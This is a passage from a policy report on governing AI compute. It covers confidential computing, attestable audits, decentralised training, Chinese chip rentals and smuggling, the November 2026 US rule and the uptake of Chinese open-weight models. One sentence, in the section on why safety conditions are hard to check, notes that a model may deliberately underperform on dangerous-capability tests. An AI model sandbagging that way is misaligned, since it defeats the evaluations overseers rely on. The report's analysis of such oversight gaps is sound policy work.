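These classifiers don't read the customer's code, data or model, which makes them easier to reconcile with contracts like the one between CoreWeave and OpenAI. Heim and colleagues oppose giving providers direct access to customers' code and data, partly because providers' own terms forbid them to look without permission except when necessary to keep the cluster running or obey the law.

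Encryption can enforce that promise. In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a customer's work in memory and on the links between chips, so even the machine's owner can't read it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this slows a machine with eight B200 chips. Well-configured inference slowed by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they didn't test whether the protection could be broken.

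A 13% slowdown would add considerable expense to a frontier training run. The slowdown might be greater on a large cluster, because Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns more generally of substantial overhead for training on current hardware.

Confidential computing deliberately disables some of the tools that show in detail what a chip is doing. Providers still have billing data, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing left energy use largely unchanged, so providers could presumably still do compute accounting and classify work by its power draw. However, they could not inspect the model itself. Anyone writing safety conditions therefore faces a tradeoff, because encryption helps protect a model from theft, a common safety goal, but makes it harder to check the developer's other promises.

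#### Proof without disclosure

The same hardware could help a developer prove that it kept a promise. A chip with confidential computing can sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded, and outsiders can check the signature. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a safety test in which the developer doesn't reveal its model and the auditor doesn't reveal the questions:

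1. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a sealed environment, after checking that it is running the agreed software.
2. The environment runs the test and publishes the score, along with digital fingerprints of the model and the test.
3. When people later use the model, the hardware confirms that its fingerprint matches the one that was tested.

The last step prevents a developer from testing a cautious model and releasing a different one. With this system, a provider could refuse to host any model without a passing score, even though it would never see the model or the questions.

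Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Running the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary inference on a GPU, mainly because their secure hardware had only CPUs. They expected a version with suitable AI chips to cost as little as five times the normal price. Since a safety test uses much less compute than training, even the higher cost might be acceptable.

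Other proposals would record evidence for later inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would tap a cluster's network connections and capture the traffic entering and leaving it. Inspectors could use the captured traffic to check whether the declared work took place. The design doesn't address whether that work was allowed or whether the developer has another cluster.

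### Why safety conditions are the hardest to check

Testing a model consists of asking it questions, so the computation on the chips resembles ordinary use. It also takes far less computation than training. If a developer collects a million test answers of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the test takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, at two operations per parameter. That is 0.0002% of a training run of 10^26 operations. A provider looking at the developer's total usage could not tell if the test had been skipped.

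Even if the provider could identify a test, it wouldn't know whether the questions were good or whether the developer acted on a bad result. A duty to report incidents is even harder to verify from chip data, because writing a report requires no AI chips.

Security is partly an exception, because the provider is responsible for some of it. Heim and colleagues explain that providers normally secure the buildings, hardware and network, while customers protect their own data and decide which employees can access it. A provider can check its own locks and firewalls, but it usually can't tell whether a developer's engineers share passwords or copy model weights to a laptop. Heim and colleagues think today's good practices on both sides would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a government.

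For everything else, a provider has to rely on the developer's documents or on outside auditors. Schnabl and colleagues observe that current audits depend on contracts or manual processes, and that auditors and developers may have incentives that don't serve the public. A model may also deliberately perform badly when tested for dangerous abilities. A signed test result would prove that the test took place and what the score was, but not whether the model had deliberately performed badly.

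The developer in the bargaining model complied only if the supplier caught more than one breach in six. The experiments suggest that a provider could detect large, undeclared training runs at a much higher rate than that. Chip data would almost never reveal a skipped safety test, so nearly all of the deterrent would have to come from audits. A provider that wants an enforceable condition might therefore base it on something it can measure. For instance, it could require permission for any training run above a certain size and grant permission only to developers with a satisfactory audit.

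### Whether frontier training still needs large clusters

All these methods work best when a developer trains its model on one large cluster. That could become less common as developers learn to train across many sites and as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls.

#### Training over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The two approaches have very different consequences for access terms.

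Large companies already train models across multiple sites. Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt by Google researchers to make this work over slower connections and with less disruption when a machine fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained with their method across four American regions did as well on standard tests as a model trained at one site.

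Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger run that would draw 10 gigawatts from about a dozen sites, though Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Splitting a run this way would make little difference to whoever supplies the chips, because each site would still be enormous and one company would probably own or rent them all.

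Conditions are harder to impose on community projects, which may have no single provider. The main technical problem for these projects is slow connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections, using the simplest method, would take 5,000 years. Newer methods make training large models practical by having each computer work alone for longer and send less data when it shares its progress. These methods are less efficient, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a project with 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result.

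By December 2025, the largest of these projects had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of what the biggest frontier models needed. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, achieved about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, while a leading data centre could achieve more than 300 times as many. But Templar was already about three times as fast as the 760 H100s allowed under the BIS threshold, assuming they ran at 40% utilisation. At its existing speed, Templar could pass the EU's 10^25-operation threshold in about four months.

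Epoch AI thinks community training projects could grow a great deal but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because they would need to find so many chips. Community training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that community projects would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training used. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, roughly $30 billion, could perform about 3 × 10^27, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

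Frontier developers may have their own reasons to use more sites. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Their training compute will then have to grow more slowly unless they use more chips, possibly in more places.

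#### Doing more with less compute

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. The rate is difficult to measure because an improvement may help a lot with programming and very little with other tasks. The effect on a fixed legal threshold is easier to work out.

If a model needs 10^26 operations to train today, a year of 16-bit training on 760 H100s would provide less than a tenth of that, about 9.5 × 10^24. The table shows how long it would take before those chips could train an equally capable model in a year, at three hypothetical rates of progress, and how much frontier training would grow in the meantime if it continued to increase fivefold each year.

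| Each year, the compute needed for the same ability | Years until 760 H100s are enough | Growth of frontier training by then |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 3.4 | About 240 times |
| Falls to a third | 2.1 | About 30 times |
| Falls to a tenth | 1.0 | About 5 times |

At any of these rates, a developer limited to 760 H100s would fall further behind the frontier in training compute, though it would become able to train models that only the largest companies can train now. Refusing it more chips could keep it away from the frontier, but would delay it by only a few years in reaching a given dangerous capability.

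Newer chips would shorten the delay for community projects, which have no legal cap on how many chips they use. Epoch AI expects more efficient training and better hardware to keep these projects from falling too far behind. It also points out that the projects limit which sizes of model regulators can control by watching big data centres.

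## Evidence on evasion through other jurisdictions

Many Chinese developers subject to American export controls have used Nvidia's best chips in other countries, and some may have used chips smuggled into China. These developers have not had to wait for better algorithms or volunteer networks.

Renting chips in a third country was generally legal until the rule of 19 November 2026, so evidence of it shows a gap in the rules. Smuggling chips, or hiding the true customer to rent them, broke the rules.

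### Chips rented outside China

The best-documented cases are lawful rentals. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

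Chinese companies could also have rented chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they mostly preferred third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders.

Tan doubts that a single rental matters much, which seems too dismissive. Tan says INF Tech's chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, on 2,048 H800s. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H800, so if INF Tech's chips were B200s, it had nearly three times the computing power DeepSeek used.

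Several people in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and run them at home. Training needs the best chips, which are scarce in China, while weaker domestic chips can often handle inference.

Moonshot apparently wanted foreign chips for inference too. In early November 2026, CNBC reported that the company was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it was also interested in capacity for training. Such a deal would have been lawful at the time, but two weeks later it would have required a licence, because even 8,000 H100s are more than ten times the new limit.

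The Financial Times reported that Nscale, a British cloud company backed by Nvidia, had about $3 billion in compute-leasing deals with Chinese companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The total includes deals at different stages. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says that Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia and that ByteDance has leases in Iceland and Norway. Nscale also discussed a deal with Alibaba, but the report did not present it as final.

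ByteDance provided nearly three-quarters of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Dina (2026) points out in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that ByteDance rented 2,304 B200 chips in Norway, but Nscale's filing for its stock market listing does not name ByteDance. None of these reports accuses Nscale of breaking the law, but they show how little outsiders can learn about who uses a cloud company's chips, even when the company is about to sell shares to the public.

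### The White House's claim about Moonshot

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls to build Kimi K3. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models.

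This accusation combines a likely breach with conduct that may have been lawful. If someone sold the servers to Moonshot or one of its foreign subsidiaries without a licence, the sale broke American export rules. If Moonshot openly rented time on a Thai company's servers, it probably broke no rule. Kratsios did not name the Thai company, and the word "likely" in the original post suggests officials were inferring what Moonshot used the chips for.

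Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, replied the next day that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and international cooperation, and that China opposed politicizing trade and technology. As Caijing quotes him, he did not address the chips in Thailand.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, meaning it had trained K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic could object to this under its terms for using Claude, but distillation is a separate matter from access to compute, because a developer could do it with chips it had bought legally.

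### Chips inside China

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that, according to financing documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers in Qingyang, a city in western China. The servers contain Nvidia's B300 chips, which nobody may sell to China without an American licence.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the servers' owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself online as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from a Beijing bank, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security, and bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents do not show where the drinks company got them.

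Moonshot disputes the documents. It says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they do not do business with the companies involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a licence.

The bank loan is fairly good evidence that the servers exist, but weaker evidence that Moonshot rented them, because borrowers have an incentive to show lenders a well-known customer. The deal is also small. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, it covers 256 chips, whereas Reflection began training Beam on 6,144 similar ones.

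The rental is worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimates is about 4.5 times the American rate. If that is accurate, export controls made these chips extremely expensive in China but not impossible to get.

The allegation against DeepSeek has less public evidence behind it. In December 2025 The Information cited unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips smuggled into China from data centres abroad. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that such a scheme "seems far-fetched" and that it had received no tips or evidence of one, but that it follows up every tip. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, and anonymous sources can be wrong, so the allegation is plausible but unproven.

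Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, could be a much larger case. According to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), it imported $4.6 billion worth of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

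A chip missing from an inventory could be in storage, in transit or at a site the inspectors did not visit, rather than in China. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, and barred her from re-entering the country. It adds that inquiries continue. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

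### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. As part of its research, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who disclosed their stock averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. To estimate a year's smuggling, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and ran a simulation to allow for uncertainty in both.

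Two later estimates, in H100-equivalents, extend this to the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | Number of sellers × sales per seller |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS's figure for 2024 plus a new simulation for 2025 |
| Epoch AI, chips leaving legal supply chains | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million | Alleged cases, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling |
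| Epoch AI, chips on sale in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million | Sellers × sales, plus an allowance for chips that bypass dealers |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Weighted blend of its two estimates |

All these numbers are sensitive to a few cases. While the newsletter ChinaTalk was preparing *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, American prosecutors accused Super Micro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. That one case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

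The alleged cases on Epoch AI's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total, and neither allegation has been proved in court. A plea agreement supports another case on the list, but that case involved only 1,776 chips.

The detection rate is an even bigger problem. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of all smuggling, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If they had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

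The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for its estimate of chips on sale in China. All three rely on many of the same news stories, so a mistake in that reporting would affect them all.

Even Epoch AI's lower figure of 290,000 is nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. But smuggled chips go to many buyers. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Chips scattered this way may help with military research, but nobody can train a frontier model on them. ChinaTalk adds that large clusters of smuggled chips may be hard to maintain because Nvidia would not service them.

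### How much compute Chinese developers rent abroad

Lawful rentals are harder to count than smuggled chips because rentals do not lead to indictments and cloud companies keep their customer lists private. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

ChinaTalk therefore ran another simulation. It estimated a range for the capacity of each known overseas cluster that Chinese companies use, added ranges for other data centres based on tender documents and news reports, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest uncertainty was the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance.

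*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets upper and lower bounds on that amount. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips whose owners do not rent them out, chips sold to China, and chips that American frontier developers use. That left about 9 million available to rent, which is the upper bound because it assumes that Chinese companies rent all of them. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth.

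If the medians are right, Chinese developers got about 1.5 times as much compute from lawful rentals as from smuggling. The ranges overlap, so smuggling could be the larger source. Either way, perfect enforcement of the old rules would have left Chinese developers with a very large supply of American chips.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's total compute from the needs of its AI companies, without consulting the first estimate, and both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the agreement may be partly luck. The total would be roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute or slightly more, compared with the 5% that Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies openly own. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that foreign rentals make up 23% of China's compute in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, whereas ChinaTalk's figures imply about 37% already.

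ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because long-distance connections cause delays. This objection is weak for a single big cluster, since the chips need fast connections to each other but the developer can start and monitor the job from another continent. Caijing's account of companies that train abroad and run their models at home is also evidence against it.

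### Prosecutions and the capacity to enforce

In a joint statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. They also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of exports, and the statement gives no totals. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, so an eighteen-fold increase in total fines would exceed $5 billion. The departments may have been comparing something else, such as shorter periods.

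Prosecutors allege that Super Micro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China, but they explicitly state in the indictment that servers reached China only for $510 million worth, shipped in April and May 2025.

Singapore can use its own criminal law to punish a buyer who lies to a supplier about where servers are going, although it does not enforce American export controls as such. Police there arrested suspects in a case involving $390 million worth of servers, according to Quartz. In July 2026 prosecutors added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and charged four companies (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*).

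These cases take a long time. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over, but the two departments announced no charges in their statement of 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) notes that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of the company.

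Nvidia could cut off a customer on suspicion, without the proof a prosecutor needs, and it acted much faster. It put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for the records.

The departments released this timeline because Megaspeed had suddenly become famous. Four days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid controversy over a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia gave no specific reason for the resignation, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

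In the mid-2020s BIS had fewer than 600 staff to oversee every controlled product worldwide, and for years it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia. Tan cites Government Accountability Office assessments that BIS was already struggling to ensure compliance with hardware controls. If BIS also has to monitor who logs in to foreign data centres, most of the checking will fall to the cloud companies.

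#### The August 2026 review

A few days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, BIS enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies got access to Nvidia chips abroad. Kratsios had not coordinated the accusation with Commerce, according to a Bloomberg report described in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The staff compiled two lists of countries. One covered countries with black markets that send chips to China, which was ordinary enforcement work. The other covered countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Because remote use was legal, this list looks more like preparation for a new rule than enforcement of an old one. Commerce had recently shelved a draft rule that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and the review revived that idea.

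### Why data centres and host countries want Chinese customers

Lenders like long commitments from large customers, and this matters a great deal in Southeast Asia because most data center capacity there belongs to companies that lease it out and depend mainly on bank loans. In the United States, large technology companies built 48% of the capacity operating in June 2026 for themselves. In Southeast Asia they built 16%, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

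Operators can borrow much more easily when a big Chinese customer signs for five to seven years. DayOne, a Singaporean operator, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. DayOne recently secured about $3.67 billion in further financing to expand in Johor.

An owner this dependent on one tenant may be unable to repay its lenders if it evicts that tenant for a breach. Southeast Asian banks have supplied 31% of the region's $48 billion in syndicated data-centre loans since 2023, so stricter rules on Chinese tenants could hurt local banks and landlords.

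It is unclear how much of Southeast Asia's data-centre capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, with the share above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. Across the four countries, the share would reach 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. These figures measure data-centre capacity rather than AI chips, and a Chinese-owned data centre may also serve non-Chinese customers.

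Host governments want the investment. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes how American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars to Southeast Asia. Johor's contracted data-centre capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2,300, according to research cited by Caijing. Taking customers from both sides lets these countries attract more money and avoid depending on either.

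They also have little legal reason to refuse. A Malaysian company that rents chips to ByteDance breaks no Malaysian law, and the security risk that worries US officials is mainly to the United States. Tan expects host countries to object to rules that cost them revenue and extend American authority over buildings in their territory. Some operators might switch to Chinese chips, though Chinese manufacturers have few to spare for export.

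Host countries have been more willing to act against smuggling. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through its territory. This rule helps keep chips in Malaysia but does not restrict who uses them there, so it does not affect the rental business. Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations in November 2026, after the Megaspeed case became a scandal.

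Pressure on one region may also move the business elsewhere. ByteDance already rents chips in Norway and Iceland. A reported draft of the November rule would have required licences for all advanced chips sent to Norway and South Africa, but the final version left both countries out. Data centres there still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

### Moving to avoid safety rules

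The American rules concerned nationality and required no safety tests, so developers who rented chips in Johor instead of Virginia were not avoiding one. These cases show that developers will go abroad for compute they cannot get at home, but not that they will do so to avoid safety conditions.

American and European developers currently have little to gain from using chips in other jurisdictions, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply regardless of where the chips are. A developer usually has to stay out of a market to avoid rules like these. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld its Llama models that can process images from the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about training on personal data, not safety.

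The location of the chips has mattered more in copyright. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British developer, in London for training an image model on its photographs. In 2025 Getty dropped that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training, which used Amazon's cloud, took place in Britain. A developer that wanted to avoid a law on training could get the same result by training abroad. The case does not show that Stability chose foreign data centres for that reason, since it could have chosen them for price or capacity.

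A safety condition on compute that applied only to data centres in one country would give developers a reason to rent compute elsewhere. A developer that disliked SB 1047's shutdown requirement, for example, could have looked for an operator outside the bill's reach. The rental market in Southeast Asia would make this fairly easy, and an American developer would not face the nationality rules that now restrict its Chinese competitors there.

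## Effects on developers and on the models people use

Chinese developers have relied on rented chips abroad, so the American rule of 19 November 2026 is the best test so far of what happens when a government tries to take compute away from developers. The test has barely begun, and most of the evidence is about expected rather than actual losses to companies.

### November 2026, before and after

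On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared the scandal over Jensen Huang would lead Washington to tighten its rules. According to the story, published by The Business Times as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in overseas capacity. Other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. They were right to expect a new rule, but a contract signed that week would have given them little extra time, because existing operators must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or stop.

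Reuters followed up twice after the rule took effect, again citing unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) covers the startups Z.AI and Moonshot, and AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) covers three of China's biggest technology companies.

| Company | Reported effect or plan | Status |
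|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters | Already late, and may slip into 2027 |
| Moonshot | Expects 12 months or more between major releases instead of six | Only if it loses all overseas compute |
| Tencent | May move up to half of its Nvidia budget for 2027 to Chinese suppliers | Under consideration |
| Alibaba | Is moving part of its Nvidia budget to Chinese chips, with more for its own chip unit, T-Head | Amount undecided |
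| ByteDance | Is moving part of its budget to its own chips, while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon | Amount undecided |

The only possible effect on a model so far is Z.AI's missed date, which the rule probably did not cause. One source blamed it partly on better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make it harder to train a model on their models' answers. The same source expected the rule to cause a further delay, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect. The company says a new design lets this model, which has 750 billion parameters, match the performance of models with two to three trillion. If so, this is the kind of efficiency gain that makes limits on compute less effective.

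The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models against American ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. An earlier CAISI evaluation (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

Suppose Moonshot's models are six months behind when they come out. If it releases one every six months, its best model is between six and 12 months behind, or nine on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the range becomes six to 18 months and the average 12. This assumes fewer chips would slow Moonshot's releases without making its models worse, so it could fall further behind than these figures suggest.

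The large companies have more money at stake. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Its president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that Alibaba might build less than the 20 gigawatts of data centres it had been aiming for.

#### Operators look for new tenants

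Ronit Jain, who runs the computing-capacity exchange Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers now have spare chips and are trying to rent them to Americans. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a B300 on Liquid Compute's index fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. But the same chip rented for $4.55 an hour a year earlier, and new orders still take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Jain's company has an interest in finding buyers for spare capacity, and Jain did not name any of the sellers.

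If American and European customers take these chips, the rule will have moved compute from one group of developers to another without reducing the total. American developers would benefit because their competitors would be slower and their own compute would be slightly cheaper.

Malaysia has a lot of investment to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), and some of those projects depend on demand from Chinese companies. Even so, Stan notes that the Malaysian government has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the American rule. American officials may therefore get more help from host countries than those countries' financial interests would suggest.

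#### How much two weeks can show

By early December the rule had not forced existing data centres to drop any Chinese customer, because their 90 days had not run out. BIS may also license some of them to continue. The companies are reacting to compute they might lose, and Reuters' sources said the big three were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

In the same weeks, Nvidia reportedly imposed its quota on Chinese business, and American laboratories made distillation harder. A simple comparison of October with December would therefore mix the effects of these changes with the effect of the rule.

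The companies also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the rule's effects. A developer whose model is late would rather blame US policy than its own work, and Chinese companies that want BIS to soften the rule have until 19 January to say how much it harms them. Z.AI, however, has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so it has investors to reassure. Unnamed sources could have either motive.

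Release dates will be better evidence, but they will take time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule the next major model would arrive around January 2027, before the licensing deadline. The release after that, due in mid-2027, would probably be the first to show the rule's full effect.

### Whether losing compute means losing influence

Chinese developers' influence abroad comes largely from open-weight models, which many people already have. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Chinese developers had taken the lead only the previous summer. In February 2026, 70% of new adaptations published by others were built on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023.

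Downloads are a crude measure because automated software can fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that serves millions of customers may download a model once. But Lambert and Brand found the same trend on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. There, Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

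None of these figures includes closed models such as Claude and GPT. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers that used a single family of models, Chinese developers made 60.5% of the open-weight models chosen. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22% of the papers and accounted for half of the open-weight choices, which implies that about 44% of the papers used an open-weight model. The Chinese share of all the papers, including those that used closed models, was therefore about 27%.

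#### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It is mainly about three of them. The details below come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised it.

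Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing. A developer can therefore gain influence without earning revenue from it, and its sales figures would greatly understate how many people use its models.

The committees' Republican chairs want American alternatives to Chinese models and a ban on using the Chinese models in federal contract work. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs drew on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from three companies that already use Chinese models. Three companies are too few to show how common this use is, and the chairs consider much of it hard to track. But the companies supplied the usage figures, so those figures carry more weight than the chairs' warnings about dependence.

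DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That makes the chairs' comparison with Huawei's network equipment look overstated for ordinary business uses, since Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

#### Why published models keep spreading

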